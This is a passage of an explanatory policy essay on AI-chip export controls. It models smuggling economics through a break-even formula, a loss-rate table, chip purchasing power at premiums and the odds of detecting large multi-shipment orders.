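Enforcement doesn't have to stop every shipment to be useful. A smuggler pays for all the servers but earns money only on those that arrive. Leaving out freight, brokers and the risk of prison, the price at which smuggling breaks even is

resale price = purchase price ÷ (1 − share of shipments lost)

| Share of shipments lost | Price increase needed to break even |
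|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 33% | 50% |
| 50% | 100% |

Smuggled B200 racks sold at a premium of about 50 per cent in 2025. At that price, a smuggler who lost a third of shipments would only have recovered the cost of the hardware. The premium also had to cover transport and the profits of everyone involved, so smugglers probably expected to lose far fewer than a third of their shipments.

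Higher prices reduce how many chips Chinese developers can buy. At $30,000 per H100, a company with $1 billion could buy about 33,000. At a 50 per cent premium it could buy 22,000, and at double the price fewer than 17,000. Delays also hurt buyers, because Nvidia releases better chips almost every year. But high prices also reward the smugglers who get through, and may attract new ones if Chinese companies are desperate enough to pay. The risk of prison therefore matters more than the risk of losing cargo, which a broker can make up for by raising prices.

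Large purchases are easier to discourage than small ones. A university that wants one server may need only a single successful delivery. A company that wants 100,000 H100s needs 12,500 eight-chip servers. If they travel in 100 shipments and officials have a 2 per cent chance of noticing each one, the chance that they notice at least one is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87 per cent

and the papers from that shipment may lead them to the others. Smugglers can reduce this risk by using many separate companies, but then they have to pay more people and trust all of them to keep quiet.
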